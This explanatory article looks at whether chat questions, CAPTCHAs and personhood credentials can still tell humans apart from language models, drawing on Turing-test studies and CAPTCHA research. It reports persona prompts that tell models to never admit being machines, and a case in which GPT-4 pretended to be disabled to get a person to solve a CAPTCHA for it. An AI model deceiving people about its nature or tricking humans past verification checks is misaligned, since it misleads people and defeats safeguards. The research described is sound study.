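# Can questions in conversation still tell humans apart from capable language models?

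## What a conversational challenge is and how its success is measured

A conversational challenge is a message that someone sends to an unknown partner because they expect a human and a machine to answer it differently. It can be a sum, a riddle, a string of nonsense, a question about the weather outside, or "are you a bot?" The best-known setting is the Turing test, in which a person exchanges text with hidden partners and tries to tell which is human. The CAPTCHA, the puzzle in front of many web forms, is similar, but a program judges the answers.

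The interrogator is the person who asks the questions and decides which partner is human. A witness is a human or machine that answers the questions and tries to pass as human. Judge is a broader term for any human or machine that gives a verdict, including one that only reads the transcript of someone else's conversation.

Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions, although a yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether machine-written text still differs from human-written text. The second is whether people can see the difference, since a statistical program may detect a pattern that no reader notices. The third is whether clever questions help, since an interrogator might do just as well by chatting about the day and paying attention to the style of the replies.

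### Turing's imitation game

The original of these tests is a parlour game. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

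Turing wrote a short specimen dialogue to show what the questioning might look like. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error or say whether the witness is a man or a machine. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes, like the one in the dialogue.

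Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many later writers took this as the pass mark. In 2014 reports claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test because it fooled 33% of the judges. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the five minutes as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. He was more cautious about a game with no questions barred. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he told radio listeners in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance.

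The machines in these challenges are now mostly large language models, programs that have learned to produce likely next words, first from a large amount of text and then from feedback on their own answers. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, which consists of a prompt (written instructions from whoever runs the system) followed by the conversation so far. Changing the prompt changes the likely continuation, so the same model can write like a help desk or like a bored student who never uses capitals.

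### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test. In the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), he described a two-party version in which a jury judges one witness at a time. The jury had to do this "quite a number of times" and would sometimes face a real man. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a weakness in this version, which was that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

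*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives two main reasons for thinking that the three-party test is harder for a machine than the two-party test. First, the interrogator can compare the machine's replies with a real person's, instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. A reply such as "not much, you?" sounds human enough on its own, but it may sound thin next to someone grumbling about a broken heater. Second, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, so a habit of calling everybody human, or everybody a machine, cannot distort the result.

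Some experimental evidence supports this. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same very small language model in a single chat and a double chat. When the model was prompted to pose as a person, interrogators were right 44% of the time in the single chat and 71% in the double chat. Without that prompt, the figures were 68% and 93%. The gap fits the argument, but the two chats also differed in other ways. The double chat lasted five minutes instead of two, paid a bonus for a right answer and began with a quiz that weeded out inattentive participants. Each of the four groups had only 29 to 41 interrogators. The single chat also had no human witnesses, so its accuracy is just the share of machines caught, and the study doesn't show how many humans the same interrogators would have called machines.

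Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, chose the two-party test because it is easier to run and because the result does not depend on how human a third participant seems. In a three-party game, the machine can win because the human witness is dull or surly. The two-party test is also closer to ordinary life, where someone reading a message from an unknown account seldom has a known human to compare it with.

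### Scoring a challenge

Measuring a challenge's success requires both the share of machines it catches and the share of humans it wrongly flags. An interrogator who calls every witness a machine catches every machine but also flags every human. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a machine is than a human to fail the challenge. A ratio of 1 means that the challenge does not help tell machines from humans, however many machines it catches.

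Suppose a forum moderator sends a riddle to 100 accounts that she knows to be machines and 100 that she knows to be people. Sixty of the machines get it wrong, and so do six of the people. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is 60 ÷ 6, or 10. Among these 200 accounts, a wrong answer is strong evidence of a machine, since machines gave 60 of the 66 wrong answers, or 91%. A right answer is weaker evidence of a person. Forty machines and 94 people answered correctly, so a right answer cuts the odds that an account is a machine by a little more than half.

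Now she sends the riddle to 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 are machines. She catches 60 machines, as before. But 6% of the 9,900 people, or 594, also get it wrong, so machines are only 60 of the 654 accounts that fail, about 9%. The riddle is as good as it was, but the odds that an account was a machine were much lower before she asked. In general, the odds after a failed challenge equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so here odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. Even if a challenge does very well in a laboratory where half the witnesses are machines, most of those who fail it can be people when machines are rare.

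Studies of two-party tests often lead with either the share of models caught or the share of humans wrongly flagged, and leave the reader to find the other. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games and real humans to be human in only 67%. They therefore caught 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses and wrongly flagged 33% of the humans. That is a ratio of about 1.4, so the verdicts carried some information, but very little.

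In a three-party test, one number gives both the share of machines caught and the share of humans wrongly flagged, because an interrogator who picks the machine as the human also rejects the human. The usual measure is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. Interrogator accuracy is 100% minus the win rate. If interrogators are right in 75% of games, they catch 75% of the machines and wrongly flag 25% of the humans, a ratio of 3. At a win rate of 50%, the ratio is 1 and the verdict is no better than a guess.

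Most researchers now take that 50% as the pass mark, and several models have reached or exceeded it in recent tests at San Diego. Turing set a slightly different standard. He asked whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman, and Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, reads the man–woman game as part of the scoring. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 man–woman games without a time limit for *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Interrogators identified the pair correctly in 16 games (43%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On this evidence, the two pass marks are close together, and the choice between them makes little difference. The language model in the experiment, the now old GPT-4-Turbo, met neither standard, as interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games.

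A win rate of 50% could also mean that the interrogators were not trying, since participants who click at random produce the same result. To check for this, Jones and Bergen include ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, among the witnesses. In the 2024 study, interrogators took ELIZA for a human in 22% of games, well below chance, so most of them were paying some attention.

All these figures measure verdicts at the end of a conversation, so they do not by themselves show whether any particular question helped. In the same study, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but Jones and Bergen point out that people may make the accusation because they have already recognized the machine. To learn whether a question helps, an experimenter has to assign some interrogators to ask it, preferably at random, and compare them with interrogators who do not.

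### Why a machine may answer differently

A challenge relies on a difference between how people and machines answer. A machine may answer differently from a person because it lacks an ability, because it has the ability but still responds as an assistant would, or because it lacks information that the person has.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a typical trick question that tests for a missing ability: "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless. Who was defenseless?" The grammar allows either man, so a reader needs some knowledge of shootings to answer. A program like ELIZA, which follows simple rules for turning messages into replies, cannot work it out. (The encyclopedia holds that Turing's game excluded such tricks, but IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing said on the radio that the judge might ask "anything", and that the questions need not really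 be questions.) Much cruder probing exposed the programs of the 1990s, and instructing them to behave like a human would not have helped, because only a better model can supply a missing ability. Once developers have built one, the question no longer exposes any system that runs on it. Current language models answer the Lincoln question easily.

Given Turing's sum, a language model will typically return 105721 almost at once, perhaps with an offer of further help, where a person would reach for a calculator or ask what the question was for. The model is better at the sum, but its quick, correct and polite answer shows that it is an assistant. "Are you a bot?" works in the same way. Jones and Bergen observe that a language model without any prompt would fail the test trivially, for instance by admitting to being an AI system. A better prompt can fix this, but a more capable model does not.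 A persona prompt gives the model a human character and writing style, and it may tell the model to misspell words, be bad at maths and never admit to being a machine. The experiment by Rahimov and colleagues comes close to isolating the prompt's effect, since it changed the prompt but kept the same model. Interrogator accuracy fell by 24 percentage points in the single chat and by 22 in the double chat.

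A system cannot answer "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" without a record of the gift, whatever its model or prompt. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which people had to tell someone they knew from an impersonator, and barred such questions because these would make the game trivial. Giving a system the relevant context closes such information gaps. Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system ten years of one author's personal messages, while Jones and Bergen put recent news into their prompts and, for games with students, the current class schedule. A human stranger cannot answer the birthday question either, so it only distinguishes one friend from everyone else, and its likelihood ratio among strangers would be close to 1.

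The gaps differ in who can close them. Closing an ability gap takes a new model from a developer. Anyone who can write a page of instructions may be able to close a habit gap, but only in the system that is given those instructions. Anyone with the right records can close an information gap, though the next day's news can open it again. It isn't always possible to tell from a transcript which gap was involved. A witness that says it knows nothing about yesterday's match may lack the news, or it may have been prompted to pretend not to know. A tester can find out by changing the model, the prompt or the context, one at a time, and asking the same question again.

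## CAPTCHA: automated tests of humanness from 2000 to 2026

The CAPTCHA is the longest-running attempt to separate people from programs by asking them something. Early versions used distorted letters that people could read and programs could not. Websites wanted such a test because programs were already posing as large numbers of users. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes a November 1999 poll on the technology site Slashdot about the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with another. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Programs were also signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute.

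The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test of this kind to stop programs from registering web pages. The test showed slightly distorted characters and was designed only to defeat text-recognition software that anyone could buy. The Carnegie Mellon group introduced the general idea of a CAPTCHA in 2000, and Yahoo used one of the group's designs to protect email sign-ups. The 2003 paper then provided a theory of CAPTCHAs.

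### A test built on an unsolved problem

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current programs can't. In the formal definition, at least a share α of people must each have a success rate above β, and anyone with a program whose success rate exceeds η must be able to use it to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no existing program solves it accurately enough in the time allowed and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. The definition relies on expert opinion because no one can prove that every program would fail a test that humans pass, since if the human brain is a kind of program, at least one program already passes.

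The definition also requires a test to work even if an attacker knows exactly how it operates, except for the random choices behind each puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a tester with a large secret book, who shows either a paragraph from the book or a computer-generated one and asks whether it makes sense. The test might work for a while, but anyone who obtained the book could pass it without any progress in AI. A riddle that a forum moderator reuses has the same weakness once people start sharing it.

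The paper's best-known argument, that a CAPTCHA is a "win-win situation", follows from this definition. Either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. The second outcome helps AI research but not the website. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected every hard problem to be solved eventually. They replied that a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time someone takes to answer it. A program that later solves the puzzle can't undo the protection it gave earlier sign-ups, and websites can switch to another kind of puzzle as long as there is one that programs can't solve.

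They also showed that repeating a test can widen any gap in people's favour. If people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and programs pass it 10% of the time, a site that sets three puzzles and requires two correct answers admits about 97% of people and 3% of programs. But the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points requires about 64 times as many puzzles as a gap of 80. If programs do better than people, repetition widens the programs' lead.

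### Letters, photographs and background scores

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs failed gradually. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a study on Google Research's site, cites break rates as high as 60% for the test on Microsoft's Hotmail, and proposes asking people for three words that describe a video instead. By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Designers could not simply distort the letters further, because people had to read them too. When Searles and colleagues showed the same puzzle to three people, at least two agreed on the answer 84% of the time for plain distorted letters, but only 50% when lines and shapes covered part of the text. Ignoring capitalization raises those figures to 93% and 73%.

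Image-grid CAPTCHAs ask visitors to recognize ordinary objects in photographs instead of reading text. In reCAPTCHA v2, Google's widely used system, a visitor picks out the squares that contain stairs, motorcycles or crosswalks. Programs were getting better at this largely because companies working on self-driving cars needed the same ability. Earlier programs had solved 68–71% of these puzzles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported 100%, although their program did not get every grid right and often had to work through many before Google let it pass (a median of 9 or 13, depending on the set-up). People also had to solve several, and Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of grids that people and the program needed.

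Searles and colleagues had 1,000 online workers solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared their results with the best that earlier research had reported for programs.

| Test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
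| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough. The program figures come from researchers who each set out to beat one particular test, and the human figure for text measures agreement between people, not correct answers. The human figure for the tick box appears to be the share of people whom Google let through without an image puzzle. Still, wherever the table has an accuracy for both, the programs do better. On reCAPTCHA's image grid, programs fail 15% of the time and people 19%, a program-to-person likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so a failure is weak evidence that the user is a person.

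The tests also drive people away. People took 26.7% longer on average to solve a CAPTCHA when it was part of creating an account, as it usually is in real life. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end, even though Searles and colleagues were paying them to finish.

Google, meanwhile, had come to base much of the decision on evidence other than the puzzle. The tick box in reCAPTCHA v2 uses evidence such as browsing history and mouse movements, and the visitor sees a picture puzzle only if that evidence is too weak. Its successor, reCAPTCHA v3, calculates a risk score from how a visitor uses the site, without setting a puzzle, and the site's owner decides which scores are too risky. This approach relies partly on a habit gap, because programs tend to click and scroll differently from people, and partly on an information gap, because a newly started program has no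 long browsing history.

Plesner and colleagues observed the effect of the background score. In one series, their program passed 20 times, with a moderate number of puzzles each time. On the next attempt it kept getting new puzzles, and the researchers stopped after about 200. Google's system had most probably flagged the program for its behaviour, regardless of how accurately it solved the puzzles.

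This gap did not close on a single date. Programs could already pass the tick-box test when Searles and colleagues compiled their table, but sites can still detect a clumsy program by its behaviour. Such checks disadvantage people with unusual habits or little browsing history. A visitor who receives a low score from reCAPTCHA v3 may lose access to a service without being asked a question, so many sites keep the older picture puzzles as a fallback.

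### General-purpose agents, 2025 and 2026

Each program in the table specialized in one kind of puzzle. A newer threat to CAPTCHAs is the multimodal agent, a general-purpose model that can look at a screen, click and type. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark by Yaxin Luo and colleagues, tested such agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse, including those running on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

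A year later the best agents could solve most ordinary puzzles. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, from distorted text to sliding tiles. On clean web pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70%, and the weakest model, Qwen-Max, 9%. Four of the eight transcribed distorted text perfectly. Opus 4.6 did worst at clicking icons in a given order, succeeding 56% of the time. It averaged 62% on harder versions of five puzzle types, which had tighter tolerances and more confusing pictures.

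Song and colleagues then counted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best under the stricter scoring, dropped from 71% to 45%. On the slider, Opus dropped from 98% to 10%. The agents often identified where the piece belonged but did not drag it there in an acceptable way.

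These results suggest that in mid-2026, how a puzzle was solved distinguished people from general-purpose agents better than the answer did. They do not show that a website could rely on this difference. The scores cover only machines, and a strict check on movement may also reject people with a tremor or a bad trackpad. Specialized programs had already reached 96% on a commercial slider that checks movement. The models tested were also from early 2026, and such results can go out of date quickly, as they did for another kind of interactive puzzle.

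### ARC-AGI-3: a gap that closed within a year

In 2024 Plesner and colleagues suggested that abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC series might make good CAPTCHAs, since people solved 80% of them and the best programs only 31%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third version of the series, consists of small turn-based games that give players no instructions, rules or goals, so they have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

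The 100% means that people could solve every game, not that every person did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the general public came to a testing centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game they saw. The benchmark's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. A website using these games as a CAPTCHA would need to know how many people got stuck, because it would turn them away.

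The models' scores stayed near zero for a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. That summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two setups differ in what the model retains between steps. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. This difference has a large effect on scores. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best standard score. OpenAI had reported the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*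 (2026), which described how GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Commentators disagree about which figure is fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to headlines that compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different setups. On a like-for-like comparison, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out setups built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. The higher score is the relevant one for a test of humanness, because an attacker can choose whichever setup works best.

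Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. But on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so a tester who treated a high action count as a sign of a machine would now mostly flag people.

ARC-AGI-3 would have made a bad CAPTCHA anyway. Human designers make its games by hand, whereas a CAPTCHA has to generate its puzzles automatically. Test participants got through about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each, and few people would spend that long on a game to open an email account. The price might have deterred some attackers, since Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. But the ability gap between humans and models on the benchmark went from almost total to almost nothing in about six months, which is a sobering measure of how long such a wide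 gap can last.

### Relay to paid human solvers

A CAPTCHA can fail even if no program can solve it. Businesses known as CAPTCHA farms pay people to solve puzzles for others, so a program can send a CAPTCHA to one of them and submit the worker's answer. The answer shows that a person solved the puzzle, but not that this person is using the account.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of having a person solve a CAPTCHA at fractions of a cent. At half a cent per puzzle, with one puzzle per account, a spammer could open 10,000 accounts for $50. Requiring three puzzles would raise the bill to $150 but triple the work for every honest visitor. Von Ahn's repetition argument doesn't apply here, because people supply the answers and there is no gap between human and program scores to widen. A program may not have to pay for this help. The paper describes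 a test in which GPT-4, which could not see images, pretended to have a disability and persuaded a person to complete a CAPTCHA for it.

Many websites accept this. They use CAPTCHAs to make abuse unprofitable, and half a cent may be enough to stop someone whose fake accounts each earn less than that. The defence weakens as AI becomes cheaper than the workers, while the puzzles become harder for ordinary users. Relay is also a problem for conversational challenges, since an agent can pass an awkward question to a human helper.

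### From puzzles to credentials

A website can ask for a digital proof instead of asking questions. In device attestation, a phone or computer signs a message with a key that its manufacturer built in, and the website checks the signature to confirm that the device is genuine. But one person can own many devices, and an AI agent can run on a genuine phone. Adler and colleagues raise a similar objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, which are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people.

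Signed agent traffic identifies AI agents rather than humans. An agent's operator signs its requests so that a website can recognize the agent and decide what to let it do. This only helps with agents whose operators want to be open about them, because a covert agent can leave out the signature. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues described the same limit in the tag that asks search engines not to read a page. Large companies respected the tag, but it could not stop anyone who didn't.

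A personhood credential is a more ambitious proposal. It lets someone prove to a website, without giving a name, that they are a person and have not already signed up. Adler and colleagues base it on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

Suppose Ana wants to join an anonymous forum that allows one account per person. She goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows her passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given out a credential for that passport. Her phone then creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The issuer can mark the passport number as used without recording which key belongs to it.

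When Ana signs up, her phone sends the forum a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the issuer's list. The forum learns that she is on the list, but not which entry is hers.

The forum still needs to know whether she has already signed up, so her phone also sends a number, called a nullifier, which it calculates from her credential and the forum's identity. The same credential always produces the same number at the same forum, so the forum would detect a second sign-up. At a dating site, her credential produces a different number. Neither site can calculate her credential from its number, and they could not link her two accounts even if they compared records with each other and with the issuer.

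This limits each person to one credential per issuer, so Ana might open three accounts if the forum accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single worldwide one, which would have too much power over who can take part online. They aim to keep the number of accounts per person small so that nobody can pose as a crowd.

A credential cannot show that Ana typed the words in her posts. She could sign up and then hand the account to an AI agent, and the proof would still be valid. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the credential limits the scale of deception. A swindler on a dating site could let an AI run one verified profile, but not a thousand. The same limit makes relay harder. One worker at a CAPTCHA farm can solve puzzles for thousands of accounts, but can lend a credential for only one account per site, or as many as the site allows, so someone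 who wants 10,000 accounts there has to find thousands of willing people.

### Privacy, exclusion and resale

The privacy objection is that people may not believe the promise of anonymity, or that someone may break it. A dishonest website could pretend to renew a visitor's credential and ask for a photo of their passport. Ordinary browser tracking would also continue. In response, Adler and colleagues propose that issuers keep as little information as possible, publish parts of their software and submit to outside audits. These rules address what the credential reveals, but they are less help to a dissident whose government refuses to issue one, or to anyone whose posts lose credibility because they lack a "verified person" label. Having several issuers and keeping credentials optional would reduce both problems, provided that websites don't all demand the same credential.

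A credential system based on passports would exclude the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document. Issuers could instead use fingerprints or iris scans, or let people who already have credentials vouch for newcomers. But civil liberties groups object to biometric databases, and with vouching, someone with two separate circles of friends might collect two credentials. CAPTCHAs also exclude people, including those with poor eyesight, but a person who fails a picture puzzle can usually try another, whereas someone without a credential may have no other way in.

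The third objection is that people will sell their credentials or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues concede that transfer is difficult to prevent. They suggest that credentials should expire quickly or that issuers should regularly check who holds them, and they note that a website can ban a credential after abuse. Their argument concerns design and does not establish how many people would sell or at what price. Short expiry dates would make a stolen credential less valuable, but honest holders would have to renew more often, and renewal is hardest for refugees and others whose identity documents are already in doubt.

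## The two-party chat games of 2023 and 2024

In a chat, people choose their own questions, whereas a CAPTCHA gives everyone the same kind of puzzle. Online games in 2023 and 2024 produced the first large bodies of data on what people ask when they suspect they are talking to a machine. The models in those games are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than the questions people asked and the evidence they trusted.

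### "Human or Not?"

In April 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched a game in which players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a human or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reported over 1.5 million players and 10 million conversations in the first month. The two sides took turns, with 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so each usually sent only four or five messages.

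Players guessed right 68% of the time overall, 73% with human partners and 60% with bots. They therefore guessed "bot" for 60% of bots and 27% of humans, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The overall figure is less informative because it depends on the mix of partners. The three percentages imply that roughly three in five guesses concerned humans, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time. The other 32% of guesses were wrong, which the technology news site VentureBeat misreported as 32% of people being unable to tell a human from a bot. People who can't tell would still guess right about half the time by luck.

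The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each bot had a persona prompt with details such as a name, age, job and city. The designers had prepared for many of the challenges that players tried.

| What the player did | The designers' defence | Bots recognized | Humans recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | | 60% | 73% |
| Commented on spelling | Deliberate typos and slang | 54.7% | – |
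| Asked about relationships, opinions or religion | An invented character and life story | about 60% | – |
| Asked about geopolitical conflicts | Current news in the prompt | 68% | – |
| Discussed social media trends | Current news and tweets in the prompt | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| Was rude or vulgar | Some bots left when "offended" | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| Was very polite | None described | 52.2% | 80.9% |
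| Asked for something models usually refuse | None described | 64.9% | 74.8% |

Players who discussed social media trends caught fewer bots than average but recognized more humans. They were mostly just more inclined to answer "human", because almost any reply about a TikTok dance sounded convincing. Averaging the last two columns corrects for this by showing how often players would be right if half their partners were bots. The average is 66.5% for all games, 67.6% for social media trends, and 69.9% for rudeness and for requests that models usually refuse. The most successful approaches therefore beat the overall average by only about three points, and the players who chose them may have been better at the game anyway.

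Rudeness and forbidden requests both target the polite, cautious habits that companies train into their models. Bots without those manners were harder to spot. Jannai and colleagues reported that players recognized vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time. Rudeness also helped players convince their human partners that they were human. Partners took rude players for human 86.7% of the time, but very polite ones only 69.2% of the time. The game's creator, Amos Meron, told VentureBeat he found it funny that people now expected humans online to be rude.

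Players also tried two other approaches, for which no success rates have been published. One was to ask the partner to spell a word backwards or name its third letter. Most models of the time were bad at such tasks because language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. AI21 Labs gives the example "?siht daer uoy naC", which a person can quickly decode. The other was to switch languages. The designers had foreseen this and told the bots to play characters who spoke only English, but this could expose a bot that gave a sensible answer to a message in another language while insisting that it knew only English.

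Many players also pretended to be bots, often with the phrase "As an AI language model". Their partners still judged them human 75.3% of the time, slightly more than the average for human players, whereas players recognized 67.9% of the bots that used similar phrases. But the joke made real bots somewhat harder to recognize, because players often assumed that a senseless reply came from a person imitating a bot.

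### GPT-4 on a public website

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, thought that two-minute chats left too little time for difficult questions. They also objected that players had to show they were human while questioning their partner, and that the game had no weak machine to test whether players were paying attention. Their own website made one person the interrogator, allowed five minutes and 300 characters per message, and included ELIZA as the weak machine. They analysed 4,730 games from the site in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

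Interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of 855 games. They judged human witnesses to be human 66% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and GPT-3.5 with its best prompt 20%. ELIZA may have benefited from lacking the wordy, helpful manner of a modern assistant, and some interrogators thought it performed too badly to be a current AI.

GPT-4 passed as human in only 6% of games with its worst prompt, although that figure comes from 18 games. The best prompt described a young, sassy person who typed in lowercase, made spelling mistakes and wasn't trying very hard to seem human. An earlier version, which made the character slightly more informal, scored 39%. In general, telling the model to make more spelling mistakes helped. Because these differences came from the instructions, they show how much of the gap between GPT-4 and a person was due to the model's default way of writing.

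Jones and Bergen also ran GPT-4 with one of AI21's prompts, and it passed in 21% of 43 games, compared with about 40% for the bots in "Human or Not?". Their longer chats and dedicated interrogator may explain part of the drop, but the two sites also had different players.

### The controlled test of 2024

The 49.7% was the best result among 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and the players were volunteers who could play as often as they liked. For the controlled test, Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played once, and they randomly assigned each to be a witness or to question one of four kinds of witness. The language models used an updated version of the best prompt from the public site.

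Interrogators judged GPT-3.5 to be human in 50% of games, statistically no different from the 54% for GPT-4. With almost the same prompt, GPT-3.5 had been judged human in only 14% of 28 games on the public site. A newer version of the model may explain the change, or the new interrogators may have been less familiar with how chatbots write. ELIZA scored 22% both times, so the new interrogators were not easier to fool in general.

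Interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a person, though not well. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and human witnesses 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The study's title says that people cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human, because 54% is not significantly different from 50%. But 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would call humans and machines human equally often, whether that was 40% of the time or 70%.

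The version published in 2025 contains stronger evidence. Jones and Bergen, with two co-authors, repeated the test on undergraduates with the same prompt and a newer model, GPT-4o. The students judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and humans to be human in 71%. They therefore gave an "AI" verdict to GPT-4o in 23% of games and to humans in 29%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. This means an "AI" verdict was, if anything, slight evidence that the student was talking to a human.

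### What interrogators asked

Both San Diego studies sorted the interrogators' messages into types and calculated how often interrogators who used each type gave the right verdict. The 2023 study did this for 783 games and the 2024 study for about 400.

| Type of question | Frequency, 2023 | Frequency, 2024 | Verdicts in games with such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk: personal details, how the day is going | 27% | 36% | 2023: daily activities among the least accurate |
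| Knowledge and reasoning: facts, news, logic, other languages | 23% | 13% | 2023: other languages among the most accurate; 2024: logic and maths 78% |
| Situational awareness: time, weather, surroundings, the game | 17% | 13% or less | 2023: weather among the least accurate |
| Social and emotional: opinions, humour, human experience | 17% or less | 25% | 2023: humour and human experience among the most accurate, opinions among the least; 2024: human experience 75% |
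| Accusing the witness of being an AI | 17% or less | 13% or less | 2024: 80% |

Small talk was the most common approach in both studies, even though the interrogators' only task was to decide whether the witness was human. A language model with an invented life story can make small talk easily. A question in another language is harder, because the model has to decide whether its character would plausibly understand it.

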